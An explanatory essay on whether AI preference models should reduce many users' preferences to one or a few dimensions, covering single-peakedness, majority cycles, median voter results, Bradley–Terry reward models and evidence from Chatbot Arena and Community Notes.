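# Should AI systems fit many users' preferences to one or a few dimensions?

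## Preferences, axes and scores: what it means to be one-dimensional

A preference model is a mathematical description of what people like, fitted to choices they have made. AI developers use such models to decide which answers a chatbot should give, which posts a feed should show or which notes a fact-checking program should publish. A system with millions of users cannot work from a full account of what each of them wants, so its designers simplify, for example by giving each answer a single score or by placing all users and items on one line. How much information this loses depends on the pattern of users' preferences. Most of the vocabulary for describing that pattern comes from social choice theory, the study of how groups can turn many people's preferences into one decision.

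### Rankings, profiles and majority cycles

A preference ranking lists options from most to least liked. The options might be tax rates, election candidates or three possible chatbot answers to the same question. The ranking xyz means that a user prefers x to y and y to z. A profile is the collection of all users' rankings of the same options. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. It is named after the Marquis de Condorcet, who argued in the eighteenth century that a voting rule should elect such an option whenever one exists.

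Users can each have a consistent ranking while the group has no consistent majority ranking. Take three users with the rankings xyz, yzx and zxy. Two of them prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x, which is called a majority cycle. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, point out that in a cycle the outcome of successive votes may depend on their order. If these three users vote first between x and y, x wins and then loses to z. If they vote first between y and z, y wins and then loses to x. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

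The choice of voting rule can matter just as much. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters, of whom 12 prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C and 15 prefer C to A. Three respectable rules elect different winners from the same rankings. The Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it, elects C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which discards the narrowest majority in the cycle (A over B), elects B.

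However, the survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) cites several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. One possible reason is that people's rankings tend to share some structure even when they conflict.

### Single-peaked profiles

The best-known structure of this kind is the single-peaked profile, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. A profile is single-peaked when the options can be ordered from left to right on one axis, shared by all users, so that each user has a favourite option, called their peak, and likes the options on either side less the further they are from it. Elkind and colleagues use the example of a parliament choosing an income tax rate. It would be surprising if a politician whose favourite rate is 20% had 70% as a second choice and 40% as a third.

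On the line x–y–z, four of the six possible rankings fit this description: xyz, zyx, yxz and yzx. The other two, xzy and zxy, rank the middle option last, so a graph of the user's liking would have a valley at y. Elkind and colleagues show that having no such valleys is equivalent to the original definition.

The requirement tightens quickly as the number of options grows. A fixed axis allows 4 of the 6 possible rankings of three options, 8 of 24 for four options, and 16 of 120 for five.

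List (2002) notes in *Two Concepts of Agreement* that any one person's strict ranking is single-peaked on some axis, since the options can be laid out in that person's order of preference. Single-peakedness is therefore a restriction only when different people must fit the same axis. On a shared axis, only the two end options can be anyone's last choice. The three users in the cycle above each rank a different option last, so no single axis fits all of them. Black proved more generally that a single-peaked profile never contains a majority cycle and that, with an odd number of users, the favourite of the user with the median peak is the Condorcet winner.

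Large populations will seldom meet the condition exactly, so List and colleagues measure how close a profile comes by finding the axis that fits the most users and reporting the share who fit it. In the three-user cycle, that share is two thirds, since xyz and yzx fit the axis x–y–z. Two thirds is the lowest possible share with three options and no ties.

An axis in this sense need not mean anything. List uses "left" and "right" purely geometrically, and any ordering that makes the users' rankings single-peaked will do, even if nobody can say what it measures. Some axes, though, have a meaning that users share. In an example from List and colleagues, people discussing energy policy learn that coal is cheap but dirty, natural gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind power is the cleanest and most expensive. The three options now lie on an axis from cheap to clean, and someone who puts the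 environment first will rank them wind, gas, coal. List calls this meta-agreement, meaning that the participants agree on which dimension the question is about without agreeing on the answer. Meta-agreement can produce a single-peaked profile, but users who think about the options in quite different terms can also happen to have one.

An analyst could place a fourth source of power on a cheap-to-clean axis from its price and emissions, before anyone had ranked it. A purely geometric ordering offers no such guidance. Statistical methods applied to users' choices produce geometric orderings, which are named afterwards. For instance, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, learned several dimensions from preference data and then asked GPT-4 to name each one from the responses at its two extremes. The labels included "Informal vs.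 Formal", which resembled one of the attributes the researchers had used to create their artificial users. Comparing labels with those attributes is a reasonable check, but it isn't possible with real people, because there is no list of their tastes written beforehand.

### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Chatbot developers rarely collect full rankings. In the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each response a number meant to represent how much people prefer it, and train the chatbot to produce responses with high numbers.

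The link between numbers and choices is usually the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their two scores. If response y has the score r(y) and response y′ the score r(y′), then

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(y′))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen over the other. A one-point lead raises an option's probability to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting the model means searching for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

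The formula is a plausible enough description of one person who wavers, but it makes a stronger claim when applied to many people. Chen, Rege and colleagues (2024) observe in *PAL* that the standard method assumes a universal ranking and treats disagreement as noise around it. Suppose 73 of 100 users pick one answer and 27 pick the other. The formula gives the first answer a lead of one point, whether the 27 made a slip or hold a settled and opposite taste. Pooling their choices is therefore a way of aggregating preferences, even if nobody chose it as one.

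### Three assumptions under one name

At least three different assumptions are called "one-dimensional". Each assigns a single number to every response and gives a formula for u_i(y), which is how much user i likes response y.

The ordinary reward model uses a shared score, u_i(y) = r(y), where r is the same for every user i. Users' choices can then differ only by chance.

A linear factor sets u_i(y) = w_i · v(y), where v(y) is the response's value on some scale and w_i is user i's weight. If v measures how detailed an answer is, a user with a weight of 2 strongly wants detail, a user with 0.1 hardly cares, and a user with −2 wants short answers. This is the simplest latent-factor model. Such models give each user and each item a few numbers, inferred from ratings alone, and predict ratings from the products of those numbers. A model's rank is the number of factor dimensions it allows, which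 is one in this case. Shenfeld and colleagues add up several such products, so their model has a higher rank.

An ideal point model sets u_i(y) = −|y − p_i|, where y is the response's position on the axis and p_i is the user's peak. The user likes a response less the further it lies from that peak. Chen and colleagues build reward models on this idea, which they trace to the psychologist Coombs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists and psychometricians have long used such models to represent differences between people.

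An example with three responses shows how far these assumptions diverge. A terse answer has the value −1, a moderate one 0 and an exhaustive one 1. The same numbers serve as scores, factor values and positions.

| Assumption | How users can differ | Possible strict rankings, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Shared score | Only by chance | 1, 0, −1 |
| Linear factor | Direction and strength | 1, 0, −1 or −1, 0, 1 |
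| Ideal point | Peak | 1, 0, −1 or −1, 0, 1 or 0, 1, −1 or 0, −1, 1 |

Only the ideal point lets a user rank the moderate answer first, and any user whose peak lies between −½ and ½ does so. The four rankings it allows are exactly those that are single-peaked on this line. A designer using a shared score could give the moderate answer the highest number, but then every user would rank it first. Reassigning the values in a linear factor does not help either, because no user ranks the response with the middle value first.

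This can change which response wins. Suppose that 30 of 100 users most prefer the terse answer, 40 the moderate one and 30 the exhaustive one. In head-to-head votes, the moderate answer beats each of the others by 70 to 30, which makes it the Condorcet winner. A linear factor of rank one, with the three values above, cannot represent the preferences of the 40 users in the middle. At best, it gives them a weight of zero, as if they had no opinion, and every contest becomes a tie.

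The sign of the weights also matters. If a model allows only positive weights, a linear factor of rank one amounts to a shared score, because multiplying all scores by a positive number doesn't change their order. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, using artificial users who made opposite choices on 37% of the distinct response pairs. With one dimension and non-negative weights, the model they tested correctly predicted 51% of unseen choices, which is about chance. A model with one dimension and weights of either sign reached 89%. So did the non-negative model with two dimensions, because two opposite directions with non-negative weights can express everything that one direction with signed weights can. A report that a population's preferences have rank one or rank two is therefore hard to interpret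 without knowing which weights the model allowed.

An ideal point complicates the count further. Squaring the distance does not change any user's ranking, and a line of algebra gives

−(y − p_i)² = 2p_i · y − y² − p_i²

The last term is the same for every response, so it cancels in any comparison. The remaining terms form a linear-factor formula with two dimensions, y and −y², which the user weights by 2p_i and 1. Fitting a linear-factor model can therefore yield two dimensions even when people's tastes lie on a single ideal-point axis.

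Having an ideal point is a stricter condition than single-peakedness. Elkind and colleagues call it one-dimensional Euclidean preferences and list it as the most restrictive of the conditions they compare that rule out cycles. It requires the distances between options to be the same for all users. Take four options in the order a, b, c, d, one user who ranks them bcda and another who ranks them cbad. Both rankings are single-peaked on that axis. The first user's peak must be to the left of the midpoint between b and c and to the right of the midpoint between a and d, so the a–d midpoint must be to the left of the b–c midpoint. The second user's ranking requires the reverse. No spacing of the four options in that order fits both users, although an axis that swaps b and c can fit both.

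The results of experiments comparing these forms depend heavily on who the users are. Shenfeld and colleagues tested their linear model against the ideal-point model of Chen and colleagues on artificial users. After 20 answers from each new user, responses chosen with the linear model beat unpersonalized ones 85% of the time, against 61% for the ideal-point model. But the researchers defined each attribute by two opposite traits, so users who cared about length preferred either verbose or concise responses, and none wanted a medium length. The result is good evidence that the linear model learns quickly when users sit at the ends of a scale, but it provides very little evidence about users in between.

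### Inferring structure and imposing it

After choosing a form, a designer still has to choose how many dimensions to allow. The designer can infer the structure, using data to determine whether axes exist and how many there are, or impose it by fixing the number or meaning of the axes as a design choice.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) models each user's reward as a weighted mixture of basic scores that all users share. To choose the number of basic scores, the researchers tried several values from 2 to 50 and kept the one that best predicted choices held out of the training data. Held-out choices are essential because a larger model can nearly always fit its own training data more closely, including the noise. The researchers set the search to start at two, and tested a single score for everyone only as a separate model for comparison. Eldagla and colleagues, by contrast, included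 rank one when they compared five ranks on real users' choices.

Researchers can also impose the rank on the same model. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used the model of Bose and colleagues with eight dimensions and that of Shenfeld and colleagues with sixteen, following default settings. The formula alone therefore doesn't show whether researchers inferred the rank or imposed it.

X's Community Notes, a program in which users rate short notes that add context to misleading posts, imposes a rank of one. According to the explainer *Community Notes by X*, its algorithm gives each user and each note one number and multiplies the two to represent their ideological agreement. *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter on learning from human preferences, presents the same kind of model with any number of dimensions. X's developers chose one to avoid overfitting a small set of ratings. The ratings,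 rather than the developers, determine what the dimension means. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) describes it as ideology, which the algorithm tries to separate from a note's quality.

Other designers also fix what each axis means, for example by deciding in advance to judge responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Chen and colleagues object that human preferences are more complex than the axes designers specify, and propose learning the structure from users' choices instead.

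An axis inferred from data still has to be justified. The justification is how well it predicts preferences, but average accuracy can hide a poor fit for a few people. If a second dimension raised accuracy from 50% to 80% for one user in twenty and changed nothing for the rest, the average would rise by 1.5 percentage points, which a designer might well dismiss as noise. If the designer imposes the axis instead, its justification depends on the designer's reasons. Scarce data may be a good reason, and so may the wish for a rule that users can understand, but the designer's convenience is a weaker reason for deciding what other people's preferences are about.

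## What a shared axis guarantees

An assistant that gives advice can hedge it lightly or heavily. If all its users get the same default, someone has to combine their differing preferences into one level of hedging. The case for treating this as a choice on a single axis rests partly on Black's theorem on single-peaked profiles and on a second theorem, which shows that choosing the median outcome gives users no reason to lie about which level they most prefer. It also rests on the empirical claim that majorities will often cycle without such structure, which matters because no reward model can represent a majority cycle. The theorems hold whenever their conditions are met, but the empirical claim is much weaker. Most of its support comes from mathematical models of random rankings, and cycles are far less common in counts of real votes.

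### The median beats every alternative

A scale of hedging might have five levels, from 1 (the assistant states its advice flatly) to 5 (it qualifies every sentence). If five users have peaks at 1, 2, 2, 4 and 5, the median peak is 2. The table identifies each user by their peak.

| Vote | Users who prefer 2 | Users who prefer the other level |
|---|---|---|
| 2 against 1 | 2, 2, 4, 5 | 1 |
| 2 against 3 | 1, 2, 2 | 4, 5 |
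| 2 against 4 | 1, 2, 2 | 4, 5 |
| 2 against 5 | 1, 2, 2, perhaps 4 | 5, perhaps 4 |

Level 2 wins all four votes. The only open preference is between levels 2 and 5 for the user whose peak is 4. Those levels lie on opposite sides of the peak, so a single-peaked ranking may put either one above the other. Level 2 beats level 5 either way, since the three users at 1 and 2 are already a majority.

Black's proof works the same way for any odd number of users. Let m be the median peak, and compare it with any option to its right. Users whose peak is at m or to its left prefer m, because they reach it before the other option as they move right from their peak. By the definition of the median, these users are a majority. The same argument applies to options on the left, with the directions reversed. The proof doesn't depend on the distances between levels, so a developer doesn't need to know whether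 the step from 1 to 2 feels as large to users as the step from 4 to 5.

If users have strict rankings, a shared axis also rules out majority cycles among the losing options, which the existence of a winner alone does not. When all but three options are deleted, users' rankings of those three are still single-peaked on the same axis, so one of the three beats the other two and there is no cycle. Longer cycles are also impossible, because any majority cycle without ties contains a cycle of three, as Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*. For example, suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. Then A, B and C form a cycle if C beats A, and A, C and D form one if A beats C.

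*Condorcet Domains of Degree at most Seven* (2023) recounts McGarvey's proof that, without some restriction on rankings, a suitable set of voters can produce any pattern of majority wins and losses. A "Condorcet domain" is a set of rankings from which majority voting always yields a consistent order. The single-peaked rankings on a fixed axis are one such set, but there are others.

### Why exaggeration doesn't pay

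Black's theorem assumes that the users' true rankings are known, but a developer has to ask for them, and users may answer strategically to influence the result. *Aggregation* warns that annotators may do this if they believe that certain patterns of answers will serve them. It also cites the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which applies when there are three or more options, any option can win and voters may hold any ranking. Under those conditions, every voting rule except dictatorship sometimes lets a voter gain by misreporting their ranking.

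A shared axis offers a solution, which the economist Hervé Moulin described in 1980. Suppose the five users report their peaks and the developer adopts the median. The two users at 2 already have what they want. The user at 4 wants more hedging, but the median stays at 2 whether that user reports 1, 3 or 5. The user at 1 wants less hedging, but can change the outcome only by reporting 3 or more, which raises it. In general, users on one side of the median can move it only by claiming a peak on the other side, and that pushes the outcome further from what they want. This holds whatever the other users report, so nobody needs to guess whether the others are honest.

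Averaging has no such protection. The true peaks average 2.8. If the user at 4 claims to want 5, the average rises to 3.0, which is closer to 4. The two users at 2 can pull it back down by claiming 1. Once everyone exaggerates as far as the scale allows, the reports are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, and the average is 2.6. The average has hardly changed, but the developer's data now places every user at an extreme, so anyone who studied it would conclude that the population is polarised.

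Moulin's result covers a whole family of rules, which *Aggregation* calls generalized median voter schemes. The designer adds fixed votes to the users' reports and takes the median of them all. With five users, four fixed votes divided equally between the two ends leave the outcome at 2, while three fixed votes at 5 and one at 1 move it to 4. Users gain nothing by lying in either case, so a rule can resist manipulation without choosing the middle user's report. A developer who prefers a cautious assistant could build that preference into the fixed votes.

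### One factor and a common quality term

Many AI systems never ask for peaks. They infer a factor from ratings and combine it with a quality term that is the same for everyone. Community Notes, as *Aggregation* presents it, uses a model of this kind. Leaving out constants that cancel when one user compares two notes, it has the form

u_i(y) = q(y) + w_i · v(y)

which is the linear factor from the previous section with the note's quality, q(y), added. For two options a and b, the difference in how much the user likes them is

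u_i(a) − u_i(b) = [q(a) − q(b)] + w_i · [v(a) − v(b)]

If v(a) is larger than v(b), the difference rises steadily with w_i, so every user whose weight is above some threshold prefers a and every user whose weight is below it prefers b. If v(a) equals v(b), everyone prefers the higher-quality option.

Suppose an odd number of users are ordered by weight, and none is indifferent between any two options. If the user with the median weight prefers a to b, so does everyone with a higher weight. If the median user prefers b, so does everyone with a lower weight. In both cases the median user is part of a majority, so the majority ranking is the same as the median user's ranking. It cannot contain a cycle, because one person's ranking never does.

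Black's theorem guarantees that the median user's top choice wins a majority vote against any other option, but not that the majority agrees with how the median user ranks the rest. Suppose three users rank five hedging levels, from best to worst, as 2-3-4-1-5, 3-2-1-4-5 and 5-4-3-2-1. All three rankings are single-peaked, and the median peak, level 3, wins. But the median user, whose ranking is the second, prefers level 1 to level 4, and the other two users disagree.

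The one-factor result also holds when single-peakedness fails. In the example of the terse, moderate and exhaustive answers, with factor values of −1, 0 and 1, suppose the moderate answer is badly written and has a quality of −0.5, while the others have a quality of 0. A user with a weight of −1 ranks the exhaustive answer last, a user with a weight of 1 the terse one, and a user with a weight of 0.1 the moderate one. No axis makes all three users' preferences single-peaked, because each ranks a different answer last. The majority ranking still matches that of the user with a weight of 0.1, with the exhaustive answer first, the terse one second and the moderate one last.

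This stronger guarantee also holds when users' ideal points lie on a line. Expanding the squared distance, as in the previous section, gives a formula with the quality term −y² and only one weight that varies across users, 2p_i. The outcome of every vote therefore matches the preference of the user with the median ideal point.

A second factor can remove the guarantee, because users no longer fall into a single order. Let three responses x, y and z have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1) on two factors, with equal quality. A user with the weights (2, 1) scores them 2, 1 and −3, which gives the ranking xyz. The weights (−3, 2) give yzx, and (1, −3) gives zxy. These are the three rankings of the classic majority cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes a related way to build cyclic test data from responses already rated for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. The researchers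 picked three responses and compared each pair on a different quality, so that A beat B, B beat C and C beat A. This shows how several dimensions can produce a cycle, but not how often users produce one, because the researchers chose the responses to form a cycle.

The consistency of a majority ranking also doesn't justify following it. Community Notes, for example, publishes a note when its quality term passes a threshold, so the median rater's approval doesn't help a note if that rater likes it mainly for its slant.

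### When scores can match majorities

Liu and colleagues study when the reward models that developers use to train chatbots can capture majority preferences, which they define as always giving the higher score to the response that a majority prefers. They prove that, without ties, such scores exist if and only if there is no majority cycle.

No scores can match a cycle, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A. If there is no cycle, matching scores always exist. Some response must beat all the others, because if every response lost to another, following the losses from response to response would eventually lead back to one already visited, forming a cycle. The unbeaten response gets the highest score, and repeating this step with the rest gives each of them a lower score.

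The definition requires only that the scores get the direction of each majority right, so the theorem covers the Bradley–Terry model and every other way of turning scores into choices. But the theorem is only about which scores exist, and training may not find them. A standard reward model follows average win rates rather than majorities, so it can get the order wrong even when there is no cycle. Even a reward model that matches every majority vote can describe some users badly. In the hedging example, such a model could give level 2 the highest score, which would be a bad description of the users at 4 and 5.

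How likely is a cycle? Liu and colleagues answer this for random rankings. In the simplest version, every ranking is equally likely. In the more general Luce model, each response has a positive weight. A labeler fills first place by a lottery in which each response's chance is proportional to its weight, then fills second place by the same lottery among those that remain, and so on. With n responses and at least three labelers, the probability of at least one majority cycle is at least

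1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. As the number of responses grows, a cycle becomes almost certain.

A rough count for the simplest version shows why. Three labelers who rank three responses at random produce a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 5.6%. Thirty responses contain ten separate groups of three, each with an independent chance of a cycle, so the probability of at least one cycle is above 43%. With 300 responses it is above 99%. Unequal weights lower the chance in each group, but the theorem's weights stay between fixed bounds, so the chance does not approach zero.

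The result depends heavily on keeping the number of labelers fixed as the number of responses grows. In the Luce model, the chance that a labeler ranks one response above another is the first response's weight divided by the sum of both weights, which is equivalent to the Bradley–Terry formula. If enough labelers rank a fixed set of responses with different weights, the majority will almost certainly prefer the higher-weighted response in every pair, which rules out cycles. This is consistent with the Luce theorem because its constants depend on the number of labelers. When the weights are unequal, then, the theorem's cycles reflect chance in small panels more than conflicting tastes in the population. Cycles persist in large panels when all the weights are equal, but then the population is evenly split on every pair.

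The Luce model also has nothing like an axis. Under it, knowing that a labeler preferred a short answer to a long one doesn't help predict the same labeler's choice on the next such pair, though real users are surely more predictable than that.

A cycle does not always affect the best response. Liu and colleagues give an example in which one response beats three others with 53%, 52% and 51% of the vote while those three form a cycle. The cycle would not matter to a developer who wanted only the top response. Under the random-ranking models, however, a response that beats every other, called a Condorcet winner, also becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three labelers, its probability falls roughly as 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses about halves it.

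### How often majorities cycle

Political scientists have argued for decades about how often majority cycles occur in practice. List and colleagues cite Mackie, Regenwetter and co-authors, and several others who concluded that they are rare, but add that the field as a whole had not accepted that conclusion.

Later studies mostly support the claim for public elections. *BallotRank* (2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 ranked-choice elections in the United States and in all 328 Australian elections in its data. *An Examination of Ranked Choice Voting in the United States, 2004-2022* (2023) finds that the election winner was almost always the Condorcet winner.

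Outside politics the results are more mixed. *BallotRank* reports a Condorcet winner in about 74% of 22,309 polls that people ran on a free online voting service. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found an outright Condorcet winner in 86% of a wide range of rankings, including sports results, but in only 37% of rankings of cities. Ties explain part of the gap, since another 28% of the city rankings had an option that tied with at least one other but lost to none. About a third still had no unbeaten option.

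These counts may not carry over to chatbots. A public election has a handful of serious candidates, thousands of voters and parties that campaign along familiar lines. A chatbot can give countless responses to one prompt, and only a few labelers may judge each response. The online polls and city rankings may be a better comparison, though still not a close one. Counting Condorcet winners also misses cycles among the candidates below the winner, and Liu and colleagues' theorem shows that a reward model cannot represent preferences that contain such cycles.

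The largest public source of preference data on language models is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, tested whether any set of Bradley–Terry scores could account for 15,001 decisive votes on 32 models. Cyclic variation, which no set of scores can reproduce, made up 4.2% of the total variation in the log-odds, compared with the 2.5% expected by chance (p = 0.008). The scores therefore don't describe the votes exactly, but they lose only about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, and no single loop of three models stood out. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the evidence against an exact fit was weaker (p = 0.06).

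This misfit is also much milder than a majority cycle. If A beats B in 60% of votes and B beats C in 60%, Bradley–Terry scores imply that A beats C in about 69%. If A actually beat C in only 55%, the scores would not match the votes, but all three majorities would still agree on the order A, B, C.

Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found a misfit of this harmless sort in 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between closely related models are more lopsided than their scores predict. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of decisive votes, while their results against the same other models implied 60.3%. The researchers corrected for this by multiplying the score gap between related models, which changes the predicted margin but not the predicted winner, and the leaderboard hardly changed. They also tried more flexible models, including one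 that can represent cycles. These reduced the prediction error on new votes by at most about 0.02%, and did worse than plain scores on pairs of models absent from the training data. If large cycles were common among chatbots, a model able to represent them should have reduced the error by more.

Still, both studies compare models across many prompts, while the theorem of Liu and colleagues concerns different responses to a single prompt. Majority preferences could cycle on many individual prompts, and the cycles could cancel out in the totals. There is little direct evidence about responses to the same prompt. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) has sets of at least three long answers to the same question, but its judges are language models. GPT-4o's judgments were cyclic in 4.7% of cases, Llama-4's in 12.2% and Gemini-2.5's in 15.3%. These figures measure inconsistency within a single model's judgments,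 which matters to developers who replace labelers with models, but they do not measure disagreement among people.

People contradict themselves as well. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined two datasets of human ratings and found that the typical annotator routinely treats similar prompts inconsistently. This complicates the arguments on every side of the debate, because Black's theorem and the cycle theorems both assume that each person has one stable ranking.

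Failing to find cycles is weak evidence that there are none. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that most tests start by assuming that majorities are consistent, so a test that finds no violation may have too little data to detect one. Toyoda's test instead assumes inconsistency and checks whether the data can rule it out. It requires the same number of comparisons for every pair, which the Arena votes do not provide. Better data would come from a large group of people who all compare the same dozen responses to the same prompt, repeated over many prompts.

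Majority cycles are almost certain in the random-ranking models, but so far there is little sign of them among chatbots as a whole. This weakens one argument for imposing an axis, because if majorities seldom cycle anyway, forcing users onto a line adds little consistency and leaves out some of their preferences. Rare cycles do not show that preferences are one-dimensional, since single-peakedness is only one of several patterns that prevent cycles.

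### Imperfect fit, strong feelings and lasting minorities

An axis that describes most users well will rarely describe all of them. In a large group, a few people who rank both extremes above the middle are usually enough to break single-peakedness. Black's theorem then no longer applies, although its conclusion may still hold. List and colleagues generated a million random profiles over three options and found that a Condorcet winner exists more often when a larger share of users fit a common axis. If rankings have no ties, some axis always fits at least two thirds of users when there are three options, but this guaranteed minimum falls to 2/15 when there are five. A fit of 70% is therefore close to meaningless with three options but impressive with five.

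The median option is still guaranteed to beat every rival when some users don't fit the axis, if enough of the others have their peaks at that option. Suppose 90 of 100 users fit an axis, with 35 peaks to the left of option m, 20 at m and 35 to the right. Option m then gets at least 55 votes against any rival, however the other ten users vote. If the split is 42, 6 and 42, only 48 votes are guaranteed, and a rival could beat m with the votes of the other ten.

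Another objection is that the median ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose the users at 4 and 5 ask the assistant about their medication and could come to harm from overconfident advice, while the other three only find hedging tiresome. If the users at 4 and 5 lose ten points for each step away from their peak and the others lose one, the group loses 51 points in total at level 2 and only 17 at level 4, but the median is still 2.

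This indifference to intensity also protects the median from manipulation. If the developer gave more influence to users who say they care more, everyone would have a reason to say they care more. The objection is therefore strongest where the developer can judge the stakes without relying on users' claims, such as when the question is about a drug dose. For medical questions, a higher default seems easier to defend than the median of all users.

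The median can also be unfair even when it is stable, meaning that no other level could win a majority against it. If 51 of 101 users want level 1 and 50 want level 5, the median is level 1. It beats level 3 by one vote, although level 3 would leave nobody more than two steps from their preferred level. List and colleagues call the median an attractive compromise, which suits a population spread along the scale better than a divided one.

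With a single factor, the same people can lose repeatedly. The user with the median weight is on the winning side of every comparison, so if 60% of users always prefer the shorter of two equally good answers, the other 40% lose every time. Nash learning trains a chatbot to give responses that no rival can beat on average. Liu and colleagues show that such a chatbot would give only the Condorcet winner, a response that a majority prefers to each alternative, when one exists, and a mixture of responses otherwise. The stability that a shared axis provides can therefore leave a minority without any of the answers it prefers.

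## One score for everyone: the assumption inside reward models

Users who share an axis can still want different things. A reward model that gives each response a single score treats that disagreement as noise around one common ranking. If majority preferences don't form a cycle, some set of scores ranks every pair of responses the way most users do. A shared axis rules out cycles when the number of users is odd and no user ranks two responses as equal. But even when one axis fits every user perfectly, standard training can produce scores that contradict some majorities.

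### How training turns choices into scores

Developers fit a reward model by finding the scores r that make a total loss as small as possible. Each recorded choice of one response, y⁺, over another, y⁻, adds

log(1 + e^(−(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻))))

Each choice adds to the training loss the negative logarithm of the probability that the Bradley–Terry formula assigns to it. A choice between two responses with equal scores adds 0.69. A choice adds only 0.05 if the preferred response leads by three points, but 3.05 if it trails by three. A few choices that contradict a wide lead can therefore add more to the loss than many that agree with it.

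Raising a response's score reduces the loss from comparisons it won and increases the loss from those it lost. At the minimum these two effects balance. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, work out the balance for an ideal case with unlimited data and a model flexible enough to give each response any score. Let P(y ≻ z) be the share of users who prefer y to z, and draw z at random from the responses that the developer samples for comparison. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives, for every response y,

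average over z of P(y ≻ z) = average over z of 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(y) − r(z))))

The left side is the response's Borda score, meaning how often users prefer it to a randomly drawn alternative (a response drawn against itself counts as a tie). The right side is the win rate that the rewards predict. Training therefore matches each response's average win rate, but not necessarily its win rate against any particular alternative. Since the right side increases with r(y), a response with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward.

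Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in a tournament. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to reinforcement learning from human feedback and explained what it implies when the people giving feedback disagree.

### A median outcome that comes second

Suppose a is a terse answer, b a moderate one and c an exhaustive one. Three users rank them a, b, c and two rank them b, c, a. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis a–b–c. Three of the five peaks are at a, so a is the median outcome, and it beats each other answer by three votes to two.

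The Borda count makes answer b the winner instead. Answer a gets two points from each of the first three users and none from the others, for a total of 6. Answer b gets one point from each of the first three and two from each of the others, for a total of 7. Answer c gets 2. A standard reward model therefore puts b first. If the developer samples every pair equally often, the scores with the lowest loss are about 1.24 for a, 1.55 for b and 0 for c.

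| Comparison | Users who prefer the first answer | Share that the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| a against b | 60% | 42% |
| a against c | 60% | 78% |
| b against c | 100% | 82% |

The model gets the average win rates exactly right, with answer a winning 60% of its comparisons in both columns and b winning 70%. But it predicts the wrong winner between a and b. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for a, b and c would match all three majorities but give a higher loss. Every user prefers b to c, which pushes b's score far above c's. Placing a above b would place it even further above c, although two of the five users prefer c to a. More data would not help, because 5,000 users with the same two rankings in the same proportions would produce the same scores.

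Answer b is a reasonable choice because no user ranks it last, while two users rank a last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours broadly acceptable responses over those with narrower majority support, and many people would want that from a compromise. But a developer who defends a single score by pointing to a shared axis cannot claim the median's guarantees, because training applies a different rule.

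One lost guarantee is protection against strategic answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that annotators may have reason to misreport their preferences under the Borda count. In this example, if two of the three users who favour option a claim to rank b last, the totals become 6 for a, 5 for b and 4 for c, and a wins. Under the median rule, no user could gain by misreporting their peak.

The score gap between a and b is about 0.3, but later training can magnify its effect. Developers reward the chatbot for high-scoring responses and penalise it for drifting from its original behaviour. In the ideal solution that Halpern and colleagues give, this training multiplies the odds of producing b rather than a by e^(kg), where g is the score gap and k is larger when the penalty is weaker. The multiplier is about 1.4 when k = 1 and about 20 when k = 10.

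### Which responses the developer samples

A Borda score depends on the alternatives in the comparison. Against c, answer b does 40 percentage points better than a does. Against everything else in the example, a does 10 points better than b. If c makes up a share s of the sampled responses, b's Borda score therefore exceeds a's by

0.4s − 0.1(1 − s) = 0.5s − 0.1

This is positive only if s is above one fifth. The developer can change the winner by sampling c more or less often, even though every user prefers b to c.

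Near-duplicates have the same effect. Language models often produce many versions of one answer that differ only in wording. Suppose the developer samples a, b, c and three paraphrases of b equally often, and users are indifferent between the four versions of b. The extra versions of b reduce the share of c to one sixth, so a overtakes b and gets the highest score. Adding one paraphrase of c would raise its share to two sevenths and return b to first place. Head-to-head majorities are more stable, since a beats b by three votes to two however many versions of c there are.

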